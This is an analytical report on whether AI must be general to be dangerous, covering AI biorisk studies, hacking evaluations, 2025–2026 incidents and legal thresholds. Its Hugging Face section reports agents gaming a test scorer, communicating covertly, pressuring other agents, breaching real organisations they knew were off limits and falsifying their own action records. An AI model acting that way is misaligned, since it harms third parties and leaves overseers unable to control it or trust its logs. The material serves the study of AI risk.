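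These results concern people who want to succeed but lack the skills, which matters because few people have both motive and skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim, who says that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and adds that those who do rarely have the necessary expertise and resources. The trial suggests that the AI of 2025 made up for missing expertise only slightly.

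### When a general model operates the specialised tools

Biological design tools have so far been of little use to novices because operating them takes training. General AI agents could remove that obstacle by choosing the tool, preparing the data, running the program and explaining the output. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a preliminary brief from an association of leading AI developers, warns that combining agents with these tools could create dangers that neither presents to the same degree alone. The combination could let novices use advanced tools and experts link many tools into one process to reach designs that would otherwise be impractical.

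In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND tested agents based on seven leading language models on the early stages of using specialised biological tools. When asked which tool to use for a given purpose, many of the agents answered about 80% of the questions correctly. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what kind of tool it called for.

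The researchers then had the agents operate two specialised tools on simple exercises. All the agents could do this, but most did so inconsistently, and their success depended on the protein. They often failed because they made errors in handling data or in working without supervision. Giving an agent more biological information did not reliably improve its results. A biologist might therefore struggle to predict what help an agent needs, and a novice would probably struggle more.

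Models that companies offer only through their own services often refused the riskier requests, or a filter blocked their answers. This protects against misuse of those models, but it also meant the tests could not show everything the models could do. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may make specialised tools accessible to non-experts and that the agents' design abilities need closer testing. The exercises covered only the first steps of using a tool, which fall far short of producing a useful design.

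Agents look stronger on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that require both biology and programming. The leading models match or exceed human experts on the tasks they didn't refuse. One of OpenAI's models also wrote instructions that a robot in a real laboratory used to successfully assemble pieces of DNA. This is a small exception to the rule that AI can't do hands-on work. As more laboratories use robots and accept orders over the internet, a lack of hands-on skill may become a weaker safeguard.

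If agents become reliable at operating biological design tools, biology will be a weaker example of danger without generality. A novice would need both specialised and general AI, as in the worked example. Sandbrink also suggested that language models might one day become better designers than the specialised tools. A general model could then be enough alone. An expert can already operate a design tool without an agent, so a general model saves them time but may not be necessary.

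The combination also makes specialised tools harder to control. The Frontier Model Forum says agents may be able to recreate some of what a restricted tool does, or help people restore abilities that a developer removed by filtering a model's training data. It also cites experiments suggesting that protections built into individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough alone. Another safeguard is for companies that make synthetic DNA to check their orders. This applies whether a design came from a specialised tool, a general model or a person, because a design is harmless until someone turns it into a physical substance.

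### How developers judge their own models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because, according to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. That condition is much easier to meet than proof that the models give such help, which explains how the companies could tighten their protections in the same year that novices in the laboratory trial got no clear benefit. Results on tests such as the virology questions influenced the decisions, and those tests probably overstate how much a novice gains.

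Anthropic uses separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, which correspond roughly to Sandbrink's two dangers. Help with known weapons gives more people access to them, and help with novel weapons raises the maximum possible harm. A language model could cross the threshold for known weapons even if it is poor at designing new ones, while a design tool might contribute to a novel weapon without being able to explain even the simplest laboratory task to a beginner.

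A company that sells a general model can run such tests before release and refuse dangerous requests afterwards. Developers of specialised tools often lack both the staff to run the tests and control over a tool once they have published it. RAND is building an online calculator for these developers that will estimate a tool's risk from its characteristics and suggest voluntary safeguards. RAND does not intend the result to serve as a safety certificate.

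## Hacking tests and the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Researchers can test an AI system's hacking ability more completely than its ability in biology, because they can let it attack an entire practice network without hurting anyone. AI systems have also broken into real networks, and these incidents give some idea of what the test results mean outside the laboratory.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

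The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a practice network called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network and has about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from finding out what the network contains to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports the first result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

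| Model | Complete takeovers in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 in AISI's first report, 3 in a later one |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models with confidence. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about 27% of the time, and in six or more about 26% of the time. The newer Mythos Preview is probably better than the first version, though, because it also completed a second practice network in three of ten attempts. That network centres on industrial control systems, and no model had completed it before.

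All 32 steps are about computing. A model needs several kinds of security skill, and it has to write and correct programs and keep track of what it has learned about 20 machines. It doesn't need to know any medicine or law, or to win anyone's trust. This fits the earlier profile of large-scale hacking as needing moderate breadth.

The test requires a lot of persistence. Suppose every step has the same chance of success and a model gets only one try at each. A model that succeeded at 90% of steps would finish only about 3% of its attempts. It would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish 30% of its attempts, and at about 98% to finish 60%. Real agents can often retry a step, but the example shows that a small gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that usually does.

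Mythos Preview's results on shorter tasks also suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the length of the attack. AISI has six self-contained hacking tasks that would each take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded at all six every time. The security company Irregular based its *CyScenarioBench* test on the same observation, that models often do well at single tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, choose between branches of a plan, or recover from their own mistakes.

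The practice network is easier to attack than many real ones because nobody defends it and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone has given it access and told it to attack, but not necessarily well-defended ones. However, the model was still improving when it reached the test's limit on computing power, so the scores may understate what it could do with more.

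Defenders can greatly reduce AI attackers' success. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers achieved 41 to 100% of their objectives on undefended practice networks, but no more than 55% on networks with AI defenders. In one military scenario, a defender based on Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a business scenario, it only slowed the attacker and cut the number of machines lost by 45%. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that leading systems could complete some realistic attacks but were unreliable. They missed less obvious ways in, got different results from run to run, and were fooled by decoy machines set up to catch intruders.

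### Whether a narrow system would do as well

AISI's published results for this network cover general language models, including some that their developers tuned for programming. One of those, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, completed fewer steps on average than Opus 4.6, a less specialised model. The two come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence against specialising.

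AISI increasingly sees hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a company can build a dangerous hacking system without trying to. But this doesn't mean a hacking system has to be general. Someone could train a model on programming and long computer tasks and leave out most other subjects, but nobody appears to have tested such a model on AISI's network.

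Models that anyone can download give some indication of which abilities are hardest to copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two of them with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. On self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it matched only Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The gap between the two kinds of task was wider for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5 on the self-contained tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the long attack.

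This pattern suggests that single skills spread to cheaper models faster than the ability to carry out a long attack. AISI is cautious about the pattern because it has many self-contained tasks but only a few practice networks. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular security skill or because they couldn't sustain a plan. A narrow flaw-finding tool could fix the first problem but not the second.

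The gap may not last long. Open models were six to ten months behind closed ones for most of 2025, and AISI now puts the lag at four to seven months. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, found that a newer open model was still significantly worse than the latest closed ones. Cost is hardly an obstacle for an attacker, since a full-length attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

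The best case for small specialised models comes from AISLE, a company with an interest in the answer. Its *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that IBM's CyberPal 2.0, a family of small security models, matched or beat frontier models on several benchmarks. The models did especially well at assigning reports of flaws to the right category of weakness. That is useful to a company's security staff, but a model could excel at it without being able to attack anything.

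### Small models and Mythos Preview's discoveries

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. If much smaller models could find the same flaws, restricting one model would protect people less than Anthropic hoped.

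Stanislav Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, tested this by showing small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. He describes the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. All eight models detected the first flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The second flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years and takes careful mathematical reasoning to find. One small model explained it completely, others identified part of the problem, and one classified the code as secure.

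The models' rankings changed from task to task, an example of jaggedness. The model that explained the 27-year-old flaw failed a much easier exercise involving harmless code that looks dangerous. Larger models were no more predictable. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a similar test by another company, Vidoc, in which Opus 4.6 found the 27-year-old flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 missed it in all three.

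A reader then asked whether the small models could tell when someone had repaired a flaw. Fort ran six models three times each on the repaired version of the first piece of code. Only one recognised the code as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. The models' perfect score on the original code is therefore less impressive, because a model that always reports a flaw would also get one.

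False alarms matter much more when a model has to search a whole program. Suppose a program has 100,000 sections and ten of them contain a dangerous flaw. A model that flags all ten, along with half of the safe sections, produces about 50,000 false alarms. A person or another program then has to check every flagged section to find the ten that are dangerous.

Fort's test left out this search. The models received only the relevant code, often with a hint about what to look for, and could not use tools or try anything out. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a forum essay, makes this its main objection to people who cited the test as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated. Fort acknowledges these limits. He argues that a well-designed system, of the kind AISLE sells, can narrow the search and check the results, so the advantage lies in the system and its builders' expertise rather than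 in one powerful model.

In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he also says AISLE's full system found six confirmed flaws in curl, a widely used and unusually well-checked program, after Mythos Preview had scanned it and found one. This is better evidence than the test with small models, because nobody had told the system where the flaws were. But it covers only one program, chosen by one of the competitors, and the comparison leaves out how much computing or human work each side used.

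Neither result shows that a narrow AI model is enough. Most of the models Fort tested were small but general language models, and AISLE's system does one job but runs on general-purpose models from several companies. A government that watched only general-purpose models would still notice the components of a system like AISLE's, though it could miss the system if it watched only the largest models.

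### From a flaw to a campaign

Finding a flaw is the first part of an attack. The forum essay compares it to noticing a weakness in a lock's design, and building an exploit to making a lockpick. One could add that a campaign is the whole burglary, including choosing the house, getting past anyone inside and taking the right things.

The strongest models seem to have a larger advantage in the later stages. Fort's small models could assess whether a flaw was serious and suggest ways to use it, but none found Mythos Preview's solution to the hardest part, and he didn't check whether their alternatives would work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* judges the newer version of Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Many people missed this gap because they were using tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

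As in biology, skilled people can fill in the missing stages themselves, so broad agents matter most to unskilled people. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* explains that an agent can now write and run programs that a user once had to write. In RAND's tests, one model also saved time by building on a different model's progress, so an attack can continue after the agent that began it stops.

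### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a few cases and stole some data.

People set the goal, chose the targets, built the framework in which the agent worked and approved the most important decisions. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, including exploring networks, finding flaws, writing code and sorting stolen information. The agent sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so someone had to check its results.

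This was misuse, with no sign that the AI had aims of its own. The AI's skills were nearly all in computing, and people supplied the strategy, so a system that knew nothing about most other fields could probably have done the same work. The attackers used a general model, but perhaps only because the best programming agents are general models. Anthropic's estimate of the AI's share of the work is hard for outsiders to check, and it doesn't account for how difficult each part was. The 10 to 20% left to people included the decisions about whom to attack and what to steal.

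### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, other approaches would fail. But the benchmark's makers estimate that they accidentally made 30 to 40% of the tasks impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

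*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation arranged by METR. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, the investigators examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

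The agents already had the answers to their tasks before they attacked Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's own summary (2026), they developed a universal cheat within four hours. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the automatic scorer would check how they got each answer and reject any they had got by cheating. They spent most of their later work trying to understand and fool the scorer, and hoped that private data held by Hugging Face would help. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI hadn't set up this check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had.

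The attack used a wider range of skills than AISI's practice network requires. The agents hacked and programmed, but they also divided up the work, agreed on rules for sharing equipment and handed projects to newer agents. One coordinator sent about a tenth of the assignments. Other agents acted as recruiters, pressing agents that were running out of time to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. All the agents that Wijk and colleagues could identify ran on one of two models. About 95% used a "highly persistent" research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. So the group consisted of near-copies of two broad models, unlike the patchwork of complementary specialists that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

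OpenAI supplied the computing power, the hacking tasks and an environment that didn't separate the agents properly. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, as testers often do to measure a model's full ability. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to work together in some situations, which might explain why they cooperated so readily.

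The agents ran their own programs on Hugging Face's servers and moved through its systems until the company cut them off on July 13. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. The attack was serious but far short of a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls it the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that their actions would have been a serious felony if a human had done them, and stresses that the attack went undetected for days.

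A commenter on a later essay about the attack asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no internet connection. Complete isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but companies also use agents for work that needs a connection. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

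### Breaches during other evaluations

Anthropic's tests also reached real networks. In July 2026 the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly set up evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Harmful software that one of the models published ran on 15 systems. As in OpenAI's case, the testers set the original goal, and their mistakes put real organisations within the models' reach.

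METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The incidents differ in cause. An agent may attack a real company because it mistakes the company for part of the exercise, a problem that better test environments would solve. But if an agent attacks a target it knows is off limits, the problem lies in its propensities, and better test environments would only hide it.

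### Power-seeking or task pursuit

OpenAI first said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to their tasks. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In either case, the agents were trying to get a good score, which looks more like obsessive exam cheating than a plan to take over the world.

The attack still involved power-seeking in a limited sense. The agents gathered passwords, computing power and administrator rights, and some joined the attack partly to get resources the group could share. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, though the agents sought these things for one temporary purpose. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay by one of the investigators, suggested that the simplest explanation may be a system trying very hard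 to complete its task.

Task pursuit doesn't fully explain why some agents gave up their own chance of success to run an experiment for the group. Cotra was surprised by how often agents helped when they had nothing to gain. This is partly because the recruiters targeted agents that believed the scorer would fail them anyway, and so thought they had little to lose. But an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help. A general inclination to help other agents, perhaps from training, fits the evidence better.

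In terms of Carlsmith's conditions, the agents clearly planned, and inhibition did little to stop them. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 then active on the message board quickly joined in. It is less clear that they cared about the distant future, since each agent's run lasted a few days at most. But the projects on the message board outlasted many of the agents working on them. A group can therefore pursue a goal for longer than any of its members, so Carlsmith's condition about time may be easier to meet than it seems from looking at one agent.

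The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained successful small-scale tests of this. They were trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Cotra still finds the falsification alarming because people would rely on the same records to find out what happened.

Cotra judges that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that by about early 2027 AI agents will be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and thinks this could grow into control of the company and its future models. Her judgement deserves weight because she has read the agents' reasoning, but "halfway" is an unreliable estimate when nobody knows what steps remain. To attempt a takeover, agents that cheat together on a test would need a goal that lasted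 beyond the test, and the investigation found no sign of one.

### What it implies for an overhang

The attack resembles an overhang in that the agents already had the skills they needed, but their ability as a group went unused until they could communicate. Within three days of setting up the main message board, hundreds of them were attacking a company. Wijk and colleagues think that agents of similar ability working alone, even for a long time, probably couldn't have reached some of the same milestones. The simulated tests of power-seeking described earlier couldn't have revealed this group ability because each agent worked alone.

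The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the inclination gap can also close without any change to a model. The public was using the same model for ordinary work with its filters on. In the test it had an impossible task, no filters and many other agents asking for help. But the research model did most of the damage, and its unusual persistence may have been the decisive change. The investigators couldn't run experiments on that model, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how its behaviour had arisen in training. To find out which change mattered, researchers would have to rerun the test with less persistent agents, with solvable tasks, or with no way for the agents to communicate.

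Breadth also contributed, because the agents had to understand research papers, evaluations and other agents' motives well enough to form a theory about the scorer and organise hundreds of others around it. They did not need to combine distant fields. A flaw-finding tool lacks this broader understanding, so it could have helped with the attack but could not have started it.

### Which incidents become public

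OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions for the investigation. It could also remove confidential information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and might have misled them, since other copies of it had taken part in the attack.

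No one can tell from these cases how often agents behave this way. The 1,200 agents on the message board were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI started, and the investigators looked only at agents that had used the board. Companies also decide which incidents to publish, and Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to reveal so much. METR wants companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, which would make it possible to compare companies and see whether the problem is growing.

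The known cases are also biased towards general models. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its own service, which it monitors, and OpenAI's agents were running on OpenAI's own systems. No developer would be watching a criminal who ran a specialised flaw-finder or a downloaded model on a private computer. The victims might discover the break-in but not that AI had helped.

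## How experts and laws treat specialised systems

The known incidents aren't enough to establish how dangerous specialised systems are, so researchers have asked experts for their judgement. Legislators have already written rules based on assumptions about that danger.

### A panel of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which researchers question a panel several times and show its members each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 members came from 37 countries, and each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The researchers invited some directly, found others through referrals and accepted self-nominations. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, before the hacking incidents of 2026,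 and 214 members completed all three.

For each of 24 risks, a member divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, assuming that nobody took extra precautions. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable such as a global collapse of democracy. Members rated only the risks they said they knew about. These five scored highest:

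| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The differences among the highest estimates are too small to matter. With cost-effective precautions, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. When all members named up to three risks that worried them most, 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 22% chose dangerous capabilities.

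The ranking doesn't show whether the panel thought a dangerous system had to be general. "Dangerous capabilities" covers much the same abilities as Shevlane and colleagues' list of nine, and includes harm from a malicious user, an AI with its own aims or a malfunction, so a biological design tool and a superintelligence would both fit. The percentages don't necessarily refer to a single disaster either. One member took the financial threshold to be $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and argued that AI-assisted scams had already passed it.

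A few panel members' written comments deal with specialised systems directly. One wrote that biology models "pose massive CBRN risks if they advance" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and gave their developers primary responsibility for preventing harm. Another held developers of specialised systems primarily responsible when those systems enable hacking, robotics, or biological and chemical work. A third expected many narrow agents, each pursuing a goal such as profit or running a power grid, to cause a lot of smaller harms rather than one all-or-nothing catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues chose comments partly because they reflected views that several members shared, but don't report how many held each view. For most risks, the panel as a whole gave the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

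### Surveys that come closer to the question

No survey seems to have asked experts directly whether a catastrophe would require general AI. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports forecasts made in May and June 2026. It compares two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks. The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the median expert's answers:

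| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts evidently expect very general AI to be more dangerous, but they still see some risk without it. However, the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so much of the 2% in the slow scenario could come from general systems built later. AI in the rapid scenario also has more depth and better physical skills, and society has less time to adapt, so breadth might account for only part of the difference in risk.

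The forecasters also considered smaller disasters, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2050 at 62%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. A program that only balances the load on a power grid could make such an infrastructure error.

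Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, most of whom had worked in government. According to the foreword, the respondents would not prioritise developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. Someone could hold this preference about what to build and still believe that narrow systems are dangerous too. With nuclear weapons, respondents most feared an accident, which fits the earlier example of a radar program that mistakes something harmless for an attack.

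### How much agreement among experts is worth

If the surveyed experts formed their beliefs by reading the same few experiments, their agreement adds little to what the experiments already show. The three surveys are also not independent of each other, or of the research an outsider might use to check them. Many of the Delphi study's authors sat on its panel, including Malcolm Murray, who helped develop the six-step method for modelling AI risk, and Stephen Casper, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*. Tkeshelashvili also co-wrote the Delphi study, and two researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute co-wrote her survey.

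A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If the errors of n people are equally large on average and have a correlation of r with each other, then for the purpose of taking an average,

number of independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In the Delphi study, 120 members claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If the correlation between their errors were 0.2, a figure made up for illustration, their average would be only about as reliable as the average of five people whose errors were independent. Showing members each other's reasons clears up misunderstandings, but it can also make their errors more correlated.

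The choice of experts also affects the result. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. Knowing more might make them worry more, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study the subject, and a survey at one point in time can't separate the two explanations. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually concerned, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

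Expert judgement is hardest to check in biology, where specialised tools may matter most. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of records of software flaws and break-ins, while biologists have no comparable records.

### What brings a model under the law

The main laws on advanced AI in Europe and the United States focus on general models. They usually combine a definition of generality with a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations.

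The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation, but only if they are general-purpose, so a narrow model can't enter this category however dangerous it is. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems mostly depend on how people use a system, for example to select job applicants. The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research.

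California's SB 53 applies to models that are designed for generality and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act originally used training cost as a test, but legislators amended it to follow California's approach, including the revenue threshold. SB 53 lists expert-level help with biological weapons among the catastrophic risks that developers must consider, but a model's ability to give such help doesn't bring it under the law.

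President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to report safety information about these models if training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold for other models, according to *Risky Business*, a report by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

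Some rules apply regardless of a system's generality or computing power. In July 2026, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would cover simple programs as well as advanced models. But such bans work only where a government controls the dangerous use, and no government controls what every biologist does with a downloaded tool.

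### A biological model that most rules would miss

Suppose a company with 20 employees and $10 million in revenue trains a model on protein and DNA sequences, using 5 × 10²³ operations. The model designs new proteins but can't write a sentence.

| Rule | Would it cover the model? |
|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Probably not, because the model produces no language, images or video |
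| EU duties for systemic risk | No, because the model would first have to count as general-purpose |
| California's SB 53 | No, because training used 200 times too little computing power |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, for the same reason |
| The revoked 2023 US order | Yes, because training used five times the threshold for biological models |

The answer is least certain under European law. The *International AI Safety Report* counts some biological models as general-purpose, and a regulator might read the Act's definition the same way. While the 2023 order was still in force, NTI thought the Act's disclosure rules for generative AI covered biological design tools. But Tech Policy Press argues that the guidelines' language requirement narrows the category essentially to language models, although some biological models exceed the computing threshold. It suggests that the EU's AI Office could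 clarify that certain biological models already meet the requirement. The result could also change if the company added a chat feature that answered questions in English, even if the model's designs stayed the same.

The 2023 order would have required the company to report on its model, without requiring it to stop work on the model. The order would not have covered a model trained with a tenth as much computing power. It also would not have covered most chemistry tools, such as the one that generated designs for toxic molecules, because they don't learn from biological sequences.

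No binding American rule specifically for biological models appears to have replaced the order. Most activity in 2026 has concerned the companies that make synthetic DNA. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes the first serious bipartisan legislation to make them screen their orders. The National Law Review summarises a Senate bill that would require these companies to check orders and customers. The bill would also set up a place to test biosecurity tools and require a review of gaps in federal powers. Legis1, a company that tracks legislation, lists five competing bills, covering subjects including DNA standards, data standards and threat assessments. As Legis1 describes them, none would put duties on the protein company.

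Screening could still catch an order for one of the company's designs, but according to the Belfer Center, screening requirements don't yet bind the whole private market. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that current screening tools might not detect dangerous new sequences designed by AI. The agency adds that the Federal Select Agent Program has the only federal biosafety and biosecurity rules with enforceable legal penalties, and that the program covers only certain biological agents.

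### Thresholds for generality and for capability

Regulators can check a threshold like California's fairly easily, and it affects few developers. A thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach 10²³ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in about eight years. Passing the higher threshold within a few months takes tens of thousands of such chips, and a regulator can find out about a project that large before the model exists. Precautions at these few companies can also reduce several dangers at once, because the same general model might help with hacking, weapons and propaganda.

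The main difficulty is that such a threshold is based on the resources used to build a model, not the harm it could do. It misses the protein company, and may also miss a small language model that has learned from a larger one, as Nvidia's Nano did. If regulators lowered the threshold for every model to cover these cases, they would also cover many harmless projects and lose the advantage of having few developers to watch.

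A capability threshold is more closely tied to potential harm. Regulators could apply the same test to a chatbot and a protein-design model, such as whether access to the model would significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Leading companies already use such thresholds for their own models. A law could extend them to specialised developers and to companies that have not adopted them voluntarily.

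The main difficulty here is that nobody knows whether the rule covers a model until someone has tested it. There are too many biological tools to test every one thoroughly, and the results would be open to dispute. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* says that panels estimating biological risk need specialists in biosecurity, biological weapons and biodefence. Respondents to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. If developers test their own models instead, they have a reason to find that each one falls just below the threshold.

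Regulators could combine the two kinds of threshold. They could use facts that are easy to check, such as the training data, the computing power and the type of tool, to decide which developers have to run tests, and then use the results to decide what precautions those developers must take. The lower biological threshold in the 2023 order was a crude version of the first step. This approach would burden some harmless research, since most biological tools are probably of little use to an attacker. Developers would have to run the tests before publishing a model, while they still control it.
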